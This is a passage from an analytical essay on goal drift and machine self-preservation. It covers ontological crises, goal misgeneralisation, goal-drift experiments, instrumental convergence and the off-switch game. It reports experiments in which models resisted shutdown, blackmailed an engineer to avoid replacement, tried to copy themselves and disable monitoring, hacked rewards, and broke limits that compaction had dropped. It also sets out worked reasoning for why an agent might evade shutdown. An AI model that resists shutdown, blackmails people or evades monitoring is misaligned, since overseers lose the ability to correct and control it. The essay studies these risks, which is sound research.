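U assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent can describe outcomes only in terms of its current model of the world. New data may lead it to replace that model, and then P and U can no longer be neatly separated. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its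 model at all. Its old goal becomes undefined, with no new goal in its place, and the agent cannot plan until something redefines the old one.

To show what a repair might look like, de Blanc used a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for a translation, φ, that gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. The program preferred translations that let the agent predict the result of a move in either model by converting to the other model, making the move there and converting back. The new utility of a square is then

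U_new(new square) = Σ φ(old square | new square) × U(old square)

with the sum running over the old squares. In the best translation, the ends correspond to the ends, the second square to the second and the fourth to the old third. The middle square, which has no counterpart, is about half the old second square (0.503) and half the old third (0.496). The agent's goal comes through intact, because the right end is still the right end.

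The same φ would change a slightly different goal. If U had been 1 on the second square from the left, φ would give full marks to the second square of the new corridor and 0.503 to the middle one. The agent would then count the middle square, which its programmers never considered, as about half a success. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and his program found several different translations depending on where its search began.

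Designers can avoid the problem by defining U over the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for what the designers care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

Learning new facts does not normally change an agent's goals, but an ontological crisis is a real exception. How often one would affect a practical agent is less clear. An agent that delivers parcels is unlikely to discover that parcels don't exist, but an agent told to keep people safe might well have to decide what counts as a person. An ontological crisis also does not inherently favour survival over other aims, because the result depends on how the agent or its designer translates the old goal.

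### Goals that training gets wrong

Developers don't write a utility function into most modern agents. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and any goal the agent acquires is a by-product. That goal can easily match the intended one in training but differ from it in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

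The standard demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the result and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere in a level even if training had put them only in the rightmost fifth. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a training method that enabled an agent to learn the correct goal in the altered levels without any reward there.

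Two components of the CoinRun agent learned different substitutes for the coin. One component chose actions, and the other estimated how promising each position was. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The estimating component gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the acting component carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The argument that an agent will protect its U assumes that it has one, but this agent had no single goal that both components shared.

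The CoinRun agent never had the right goal, but further training can also change a goal that was right at first. The weights of a trained model hold both its knowledge and whatever gives rise to its goals, so training meant to improve one can alter the other. The agent does not choose these changes, so the reasoning about 4 parcels against 10 does not apply. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a study of agents that improve themselves, reports a cumulative decline in safe behaviour when the underlying model keeps changing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an older and cruder case, Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was writing hateful tweets.

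The *Overview* also describes how an instrumental goal could become a final one, which it calls intrinsification. People first want money for what it buys, but some later want it for its own sake. Receiving money can activate the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes do, perhaps because money and pleasure have often gone together. A reinforcement learning agent might similarly come to pursue a condition that has regularly accompanied its rewards. If that condition were having power or continuing to run, the agent would have roughly the aim predicted in the original claim. The *Overview* presents its section on goal drift as its most speculative, and the support for this part is an analogy with people.

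Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments provides some direct evidence. They put an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it picked up. In the test mazes there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

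The agent learned to pursue keys as if they were an end in themselves because picking them up had led to reward so regularly during training. For an agent to learn to pursue survival in the same way, training would have to reward staying in operation just as regularly. Many video games do this, since a character that dies can earn nothing more. An agent that learns to write code or keep accounts probably seldom loses reward by being shut down, although longer and more independent training tasks could change that.

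### When the mission is a piece of text

A U is just as hard to find inside a language-model agent. The operator states the mission in a system prompt, which holds standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Every later message, result and reply is added to the same input, called the context, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model responds to the whole context, so the mission is one passage among many.

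Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested how well an agent keeps following that passage. They had an agent manage a portfolio at a fictional firm, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks made the two goals incompatible. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news of struggling returns or successful rivals, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once it had begun to stray from its goal, it also received articles praising its new direction. No message directly told it to change its goal.

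Their drift score is the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks matching its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score is 1. With plainly worded goals, the four models they tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other consideration completely, removed most of the drift.

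Arike and colleagues then made the task harder. They told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to its real goal of cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and they scored the agent on the next ten quarters. This time they measured both what the agent bought and whether it failed to sell its old high-emission stocks.

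| Model | 30 quarters of pressure, plainly worded profit goal | Return to the emissions goal after a temporary profit phase, emphatic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | no drift in its purchases in 240 runs; slight failure to sell in the hardest cases |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial drift, growing with the length of the temporary phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | almost no drift in its purchases without added pressure, but a growing failure to sell |
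| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst performers under the plain instruction but the best in the harder test, where the instruction was emphatic. Some of the drift therefore seems to have occurred because the plain instruction was ambiguous. A manager whose stakeholders keep writing about polluted groundwater might reasonably conclude that the firm wants some balance. Consistent with this, the messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train these models to have.

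The harder test suggests a different cause: the agent imitates its own earlier actions. After a long profit phase, the context is full of examples of the agent buying profitable stocks, and the most likely continuation is to buy more. To check whether length alone was responsible, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They regard this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, the agent is closer to repeating a habit than to pursuing a new goal. But the agent's stated goal sometimes changed too. When asked at the end of the run, GPT-4o mini gave a goal other than its real one in a large majority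 of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. All the newer models showed essentially no drift when given an emphatic profit goal and put under pressure for 30 quarters. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and gave its whole history to a newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

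After a 32-quarter temporary phase and a similar handover, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered. Most other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell their old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, but it could equally be a failure to act fully on a goal the models had recognised.

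When self-replicating software passes its history to a copy, the copy may pick up its parent's habits even if its own weights and instructions are sound. A better model that takes over from a weaker one may also do so. The effect varied with the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, where they were assigned to put insured patients first but were under pressure to put the sickest first. When newer models took over from an agent that was already drifting, all except Qwen3 largely returned to the assigned goal. The drift score measures only departure from that goal, and in this case many people would prefer the agent that departed from it.

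An agent's history can also lead it to keep pursuing a mission that its operator has withdrawn. In another test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to an emissions goal without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. To the operator, this looks like drift, although the agent's behaviour has not changed.

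### Summaries, memories and chains of agents

Agents that run for days produce more text than fits in a model's context, so the scaffold periodically replaces the context with a summary, a step called compaction. Anything the summary omits is lost unless the agent can find it elsewhere. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that compaction can silently delete the safety rules an agent is supposed to follow. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that the goal and the record of progress usually survive because the agent can reread its files, while the rules often exist only in the context. A coding agent may thus continue its task without the rule that it must not touch the customer database.

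*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening an agent's context from the effect of losing its limits. No agent went outside its limits in 100 runs with the full context or in 100 runs with a compacted context that kept the limits. Violations rose substantially only when the summary left the limits out, although the task was legitimate in every condition. This is good evidence that omitting the limits caused the violations, and copying them word for word into every summary may be a simple remedy. It would not help with every kind of drift, however. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal has disappeared from later contexts and cases where it is still there but the agent no longer connects it with the right object.

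Persistent memory, which carries an agent's notes from one job to the next, can also change what an agent pursues, though more slowly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can distort stored preferences, and how biases that build up in memory can move an agent away from its instructions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports test scenarios in which no model behaved unsafely without memory, but some did after accumulating experience. In a customer-service scenario, the change could come abruptly after particular incidents. One of the failures was reward hacking, in which an agent pursues the measure of success at the expense of the goal it was meant to measure. In these cases an agent's experience changes what it later pursues, as premise 3 requires, without any change to its weights.

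When agents pass work to one another, they seem mainly to lose qualifications. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents doing office work, followed a manager's message through several handoffs. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty. The scope of the task hardly changed, with drift between 0 and 3.3 per cent at each handoff. In one recorded case, an agent noticed that an approval was missing, but several exchanges later it sent out a claim that the approval existed. Each message in such a chain can look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about drift in general, and notes that a check at the end may find the problem only after much wasted work. It proposes a second agent that watches the first and corrects it along the way.

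Researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether a learning agent has come to pursue something else. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the proposed measures as early and unstandardised. An agent that changes its priorities in response to new intelligence, as it should, may appear to act exactly like one that changes them because it has misread its orders.

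### What the agents drifted towards

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) illustrates drift with a hypothetical coding agent that decides to copy its weights to an outside server to avoid shutdown. In the experiments described here, agents drifted towards profit or lower emissions, treating the sickest patients first, higher ratings, or finishing a job without its restrictions, but none of the measured drift was towards self-preservation.

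When the drift had a consistent direction, it often followed values developers had trained into the model. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values, applying pressure through comments in the code the agents were working on. Violations of instructions tended to increase over time. The agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted abandoning instructions that favoured them. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem, but disobeying an instruction because it threatens someone's privacy is very different from working for one's own survival.

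The experiments found no self-preservation, but they gave it little chance to appear, which weakens the evidence against it. An agent that can only buy and sell two kinds of stock can only drift from one to the other. A fairer test would give an agent a long, ordinary task and some control over its own hosting budget, backups and running time, without threatening it or mentioning shutdown. Researchers could then measure whether the share of effort it devotes to those things grows beyond what the task needs.

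## Why would a program try to keep itself running?

A program might try to keep running even if its goal has not drifted. An agent that pursues exactly the goal its makers intended has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it could do more for that goal by continuing to run. Self-preservation would then be a side effect of the mission, so premise 4 could be true of an agent even if premise 3 were false.

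### Survival as a means

The best-known version of this argument comes from Steve Omohundro, who also argued that capable systems will protect their goals. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes several "drives" that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, summarises them as becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, acquiring resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. The argument about shutdown has four steps:

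1. The agent has a goal that depends on what happens later.
2. It predicts that the goal will fare better if it is still running to work on it.
3. It can do something to make its shutdown less likely.
4. Doing so helps the goal more than it costs the goal.

An agent that always chooses what best serves its goal will then act to stay running.

Suppose the parcel agent has ten parcels to deliver tomorrow and expects a 20 per cent chance that a technician will shut it down overnight. If it does nothing, it can expect to deliver 0.8 × 10 = 8 parcels. It could instead move to a machine that nobody will switch off, but the move would make one parcel late, leaving 9. Its utility function counts only parcels, so it moves. If the move made three parcels late, it would expect to deliver only 7 and would stay.

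The agent is still trying to deliver parcels, and it uses the same rule it used to choose between the motorway and the back road. It feels no fear and does not need to be conscious. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The argument fails for an agent that does not meet every step. An agent gains nothing by continuing to run if it has finished its only task or expects somebody else to finish the task equally well. A spam filter has no model of its own shutdown, so it does not reach step 2.

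Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things, such as staying in existence, would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that survival would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue survival. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

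The parcel agent moved because its utility function counted only parcels. If the function had also given weight to leaving the technician's decisions alone, moving would have had another disadvantage in step 4, perhaps one large enough to keep the agent where it was.

### Counting goals

The phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made it precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between states and a reward function assigns each state a number.

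A toy case shows the idea. An agent must choose one of n + 1 states and will then stay in it for good. One of these states is shutdown. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each state's reward is an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Every state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, which gives

P(shutdown is best) = 1/(n + 1)

If the agent has one alternative to shutdown, the probability of shutdown is 50 per cent. With nine alternatives it is 10 per cent, and with 99 it is 1 per cent. The probability falls because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes, not because the agent particularly dislikes it.

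Turner and colleagues' theorem does not assume that rewards are drawn at random. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of reassigning its numbers to different states. For example, if a program can end in shutdown or one of two other states, rewards of 5, 3 and 1 can be arranged in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in only two of them, so the program does better by avoiding shutdown in the other four. When Turner and colleagues write that "most reward functions" favour avoiding shutdown, they mean most of the arrangements of any given set of rewards.

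They also define power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from the state it is in:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ at each step. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one neighbour and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. "Power" in this sense means having options and need not involve control over anybody.

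Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game ends. Other directions lead to thousands of ways to spend the rest of the game. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future will therefore avoid the ghost under most reward functions, including ones that are nothing like Pac-Man's real scoring. By the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to stand for ever on any one spot in a room. It can still cross that spot, because it can leave again, but it has to avoid entering shutdown because it cannot leave that state.

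The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to hold for them too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two extensions. Turner and Tadepalli covered a broader class of decision-makers in 2022. Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since cautioned that trained agents do not optimise reward, which weakens the link between his theorem and real systems.

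### Two objections to the counting

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, but disputes that random desires generally favour survival. He proves that, in a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. The toy case gives the same result when shutdown has only one alternative.

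A bias does appear when one act leads to further choices. Gallow imagines an agent that can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will probably wait, because it will take today's prize only if it prefers that prize to every later one. But he denies that a preference for having more choices later is a preference for survival. Suppose the agent can choose a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, the agent has 11 plans, because it can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never. Ten of these plans begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely, as Gallow assumes, the agent will probably risk its life in the first round.

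The example shows that random desires do not always favour survival. However, it works because staying safe leaves the agent with nothing more to decide. Usually, shutdown ends an agent's choices and continuing to run preserves them. Gallow's result is therefore compatible with a bias against shutdown in many ordinary cases. He stresses that this bias may be small, because an act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely.

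He also questions whether an agent would care only about the final outcome. An agent that calculates digits of π might reasonably prefer not to stop to gather resources, even if they would help later. Formal treatments, including the one by Turner and colleagues, often leave out such preferences.

Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random, and that its desire for one outcome is independent of its desire for any other. This is open to doubt, because an agent that values nine parcels arriving on time probably values ten as well. In an online reply to critics, Gallow wrote that he had chosen the most natural distribution of desires he could find, and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution makes power-seeking likely.

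Thorstad argues that counting reward functions is not a sound way to predict behaviour. In his example, he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. The four values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. But his genes, upbringing and experience made some values far more probable than others, so it would be absurd to conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal. Training similarly makes some goals more probable than others, and the count does not account for that.

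His second example is Dreamland. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of connected rooms that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a clever agent would see that the rooms are much the same and ignore their number. In the second case, the number of states outside shutdown is weak evidence of whether the agent will avoid shutdown.

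These objections are strong reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate them, noting that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But training could also make goals that favour survival more common than random assignment would, because most useful jobs require an agent to be running and developers rarely reward one for being off. Whether training makes such goals more or less common depends on the particular system.

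Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection matters for arguments about human extinction, but much less for whether a program would try to keep itself running.

### When an agent should leave its off switch alone

An agent can also have a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as a game between a human and a robot whose only goal is to do what the human values, although the robot is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can bypass the human and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

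Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. So the robot does better by leaving its off switch enabled, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

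The result depends on how sure the robot is and how often the human errs:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 100% | 20% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the possible gain and loss are both 10, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, where p is the robot's confidence in the action and e is the human's error rate. Whenever the gain and loss are equal, waiting is better if p is less than 1 − e, meaning the robot is less sure of the action than the human is reliable. A constant error rate is a simplification, because the humans in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

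For waiting to be worthwhile, the robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence. If it thinks shutdowns happen at random, it learns nothing by waiting. With a 50 per cent chance of a random shutdown, an action worth 2 on average is worth only 1 if the robot waits.

In this model, a program that keeps learning can stop deferring to people simply because it has learned more, or thinks it has, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose the robot starts 60 per cent sure that an action is good, and observing the human gradually raises this to 90 per cent. If she errs 20 per cent of the time, the robot will defer to her until its confidence passes 80 per cent and bypass her after that, while still aiming to do what she values.

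Sometimes bypassing the human is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch. The danger is overconfidence, which they conclude will make an agent hard to correct. Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants protects the off switch but makes the robot less effective, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

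*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each player see only part of the situation, and proves that the robot may then have a reason to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, a perfectly rational person who doesn't know about the roadworks might stop the van when it leaves the motorway, even though she would want the detour if she knew.

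Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only from whether she presses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. All these results also assume that the robot's goal is to serve the human. An agent whose utility function only counts parcels would gain nothing from her judgement about whether parcels matter.

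### What would the agent be preserving?

A person has one body, so self-preservation usually has an obvious meaning. For software it could mean preserving a single process, the whole set of copies, or only the goal.

On the instrumental argument, an agent has reason to do whatever keeps work on its goal going. Suppose the parcel agent starts a copy on a second host, and each host independently has a 20 per cent chance of going down overnight. The chance that at least one keeps running is 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single host. If either copy can deliver all ten parcels and copying causes no delay, the expected number of deliveries rises from 8 to 9.6. A third copy raises it only to 9.92. An agent that copies itself to complete its task therefore has less reason to make each further copy, whereas selection among copies can keep favouring the lines that make more.

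Once another copy can take over, the agent may have no reason to resist having its own process stopped. It may even shut itself down to save money. An operator who sees this could conclude that the agent accepts human control, when it has only judged that one process to be dispensable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that the robot in their game could stand for all AI systems. If it stands for every copy of an agent, the human needs a switch that can stop them all.

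If one operator can shut down all the hosts together, their failures aren't independent, and ten copies on those hosts may be no safer than one. An agent could survive that shutdown only if it had a copy on a machine the operator didn't control.

If the goal is what matters, the successor doesn't have to be a copy. The parcel agent could accept being replaced by a different program or a human dispatcher that would deliver the parcels at least as well. If capable agents do protect their goals, it would have more reason to resist an update that kept its process running but changed its goal than to resist such a replacement. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

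Ending a language-model agent's process may destroy very little. The weights remain on the server, the notes may be in a file, and a new process can use both to continue the task. Deleting the notes could damage the task more than ending the process would, and retraining the weights could change how every future copy behaves. A report that an agent resisted shutdown is therefore incomplete without an explanation of what the agent expected to lose.

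### Survival without the calculation

An agent can also preserve itself without working out that survival would serve its goal. The simplest reason is that someone designed it to. Shoch and Hupp gave their existential worm no task except to keep itself running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that some operators may deliberately release self-preserving AI systems for profit, to cause harm, or because they want such systems to replace humanity. A program of this kind could be very dangerous, but by preserving itself it would be carrying out its original mission.

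A program might also learn to preserve itself by imitating human writing. Language models learn from text by people who mostly want to stay alive and who often write about characters who do too. Bengio and colleagues worry that a highly capable agent could pick up ordinary human self-preservation in this way. If a model's input resembles a story in which engineers are about to switch off an intelligent machine, the model could write a plausible continuation in which the machine resists. The model's scaffold could then carry out the commands in that continuation, even if resisting did nothing for the assigned task.

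Training that rewards finished tasks may have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, the reward often depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Chin reports that Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, has suggested this may teach models to work around obstacles to the answer. A shutdown command would then be one more obstacle, like a missing file or a broken program. Developers cannot simply train this persistence away, because it also makes agents useful on long projects.

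Reward can also give a program a more direct reason to survive. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards and gives itself the maximum. It then has a reason to keep running and to gather resources so that nobody can stop the rewards. They cite work showing that taking control in this way, if an agent can do it, is the best strategy for maximising reward. Everitt and colleagues' "survival agent" reaches the same position by rewriting its own utility function.

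These explanations make different predictions, so experiments could help to tell them apart. If an agent resists shutdown for the sake of its task, it should stop resisting when a reliable successor will finish the task. If it resists out of imitation, a dramatic message about permanent deletion should produce more resistance than a dry notice with the same consequences. If it has learned to push past obstacles, it should bypass a password prompt or a spending limit about as readily as it resists shutdown, even though neither threatens its existence. More than one of these causes could also operate in the same agent.

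## Do present AI systems resist being shut down or replaced?

Some AI models resist shutdown in experiments, but how often depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and the task it is doing. Palisade Research ran the best-known tests in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave a model a series of maths problems, and it had to run a small program to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. A compliant model would make the request anyway and let itself be shut down. In the first trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had one.

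In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports results from a fuller version of the study, which covered thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they were not told to accept it. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

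Chin gives a different figure for Grok 4 under the strengthened instruction, about 90 per cent. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, because Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording.

Thorstad thinks the study is weak evidence that AI systems in general will be hard to shut down. It used a single task in which nobody could be hurt, and he attributes most of the resistance to Grok 4. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which models were told to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who write instructions for an agent will often forget to mention shutdown.

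### When two instructions conflict

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models were mostly confused, because the user had told them to solve the problems and accepting the shutdown would prevent that. They rebuilt Palisade's environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each version of the instructions. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so a model that tried to save its answers before stopping also failed.

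Gemini complied with shutdown 7 per cent of the time when its instructions did not mention it. The rate rose to 84 per cent when the user warned that a shutdown notice might appear and that Gemini must comply. It reached 100 per cent when the instructions also said that shutdown took precedence and that Gemini should keep requesting problems. The instruction to keep requesting problems was necessary because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

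Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe the model itself and that a newer one would replace it. Gemini still complied every time. So did o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. All three also complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

The true failure rate could be above zero even though a thousand runs produced no failures. At a true rate of 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent, so the rate for this wording is probably below 0.3 per cent. It could be much higher for other wordings. The researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment and found them less effective than their own wording. They concluded that the environment is too sensitive to wording to show whether a model mildly prefers to stay on.

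### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 acted as an office assistant. It was given emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* reports that the model tried blackmail in 84 percent of these tests.

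In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Chin summarises, Aengus Lynch and colleagues extended the work by giving 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. Some versions of the scenario threatened the model with replacement, some gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and some did both. The researchers deliberately closed off less harmful options, and most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some versions. A direct instruction not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic said it had not seen anything like this in real use.

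The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out that some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without a conflict of goals. This is harder to explain as an attempt to complete a task.

In an earlier test, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced. By Chin's account, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of runs, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1 per cent of runs.

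The blackmail rates Anthropic published for its own models are now out of date. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the same evaluation. But Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Anthropic did not train its later models on those scenarios, so their zeros are better evidence, though by then the blackmail story had spread widely on the internet, which such models learn from.

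### Interrupting ordinary work

In the largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and examined what the model did next. The test involved no blackmail or fictional company. It used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten positions per task, there were 63,000 trials.

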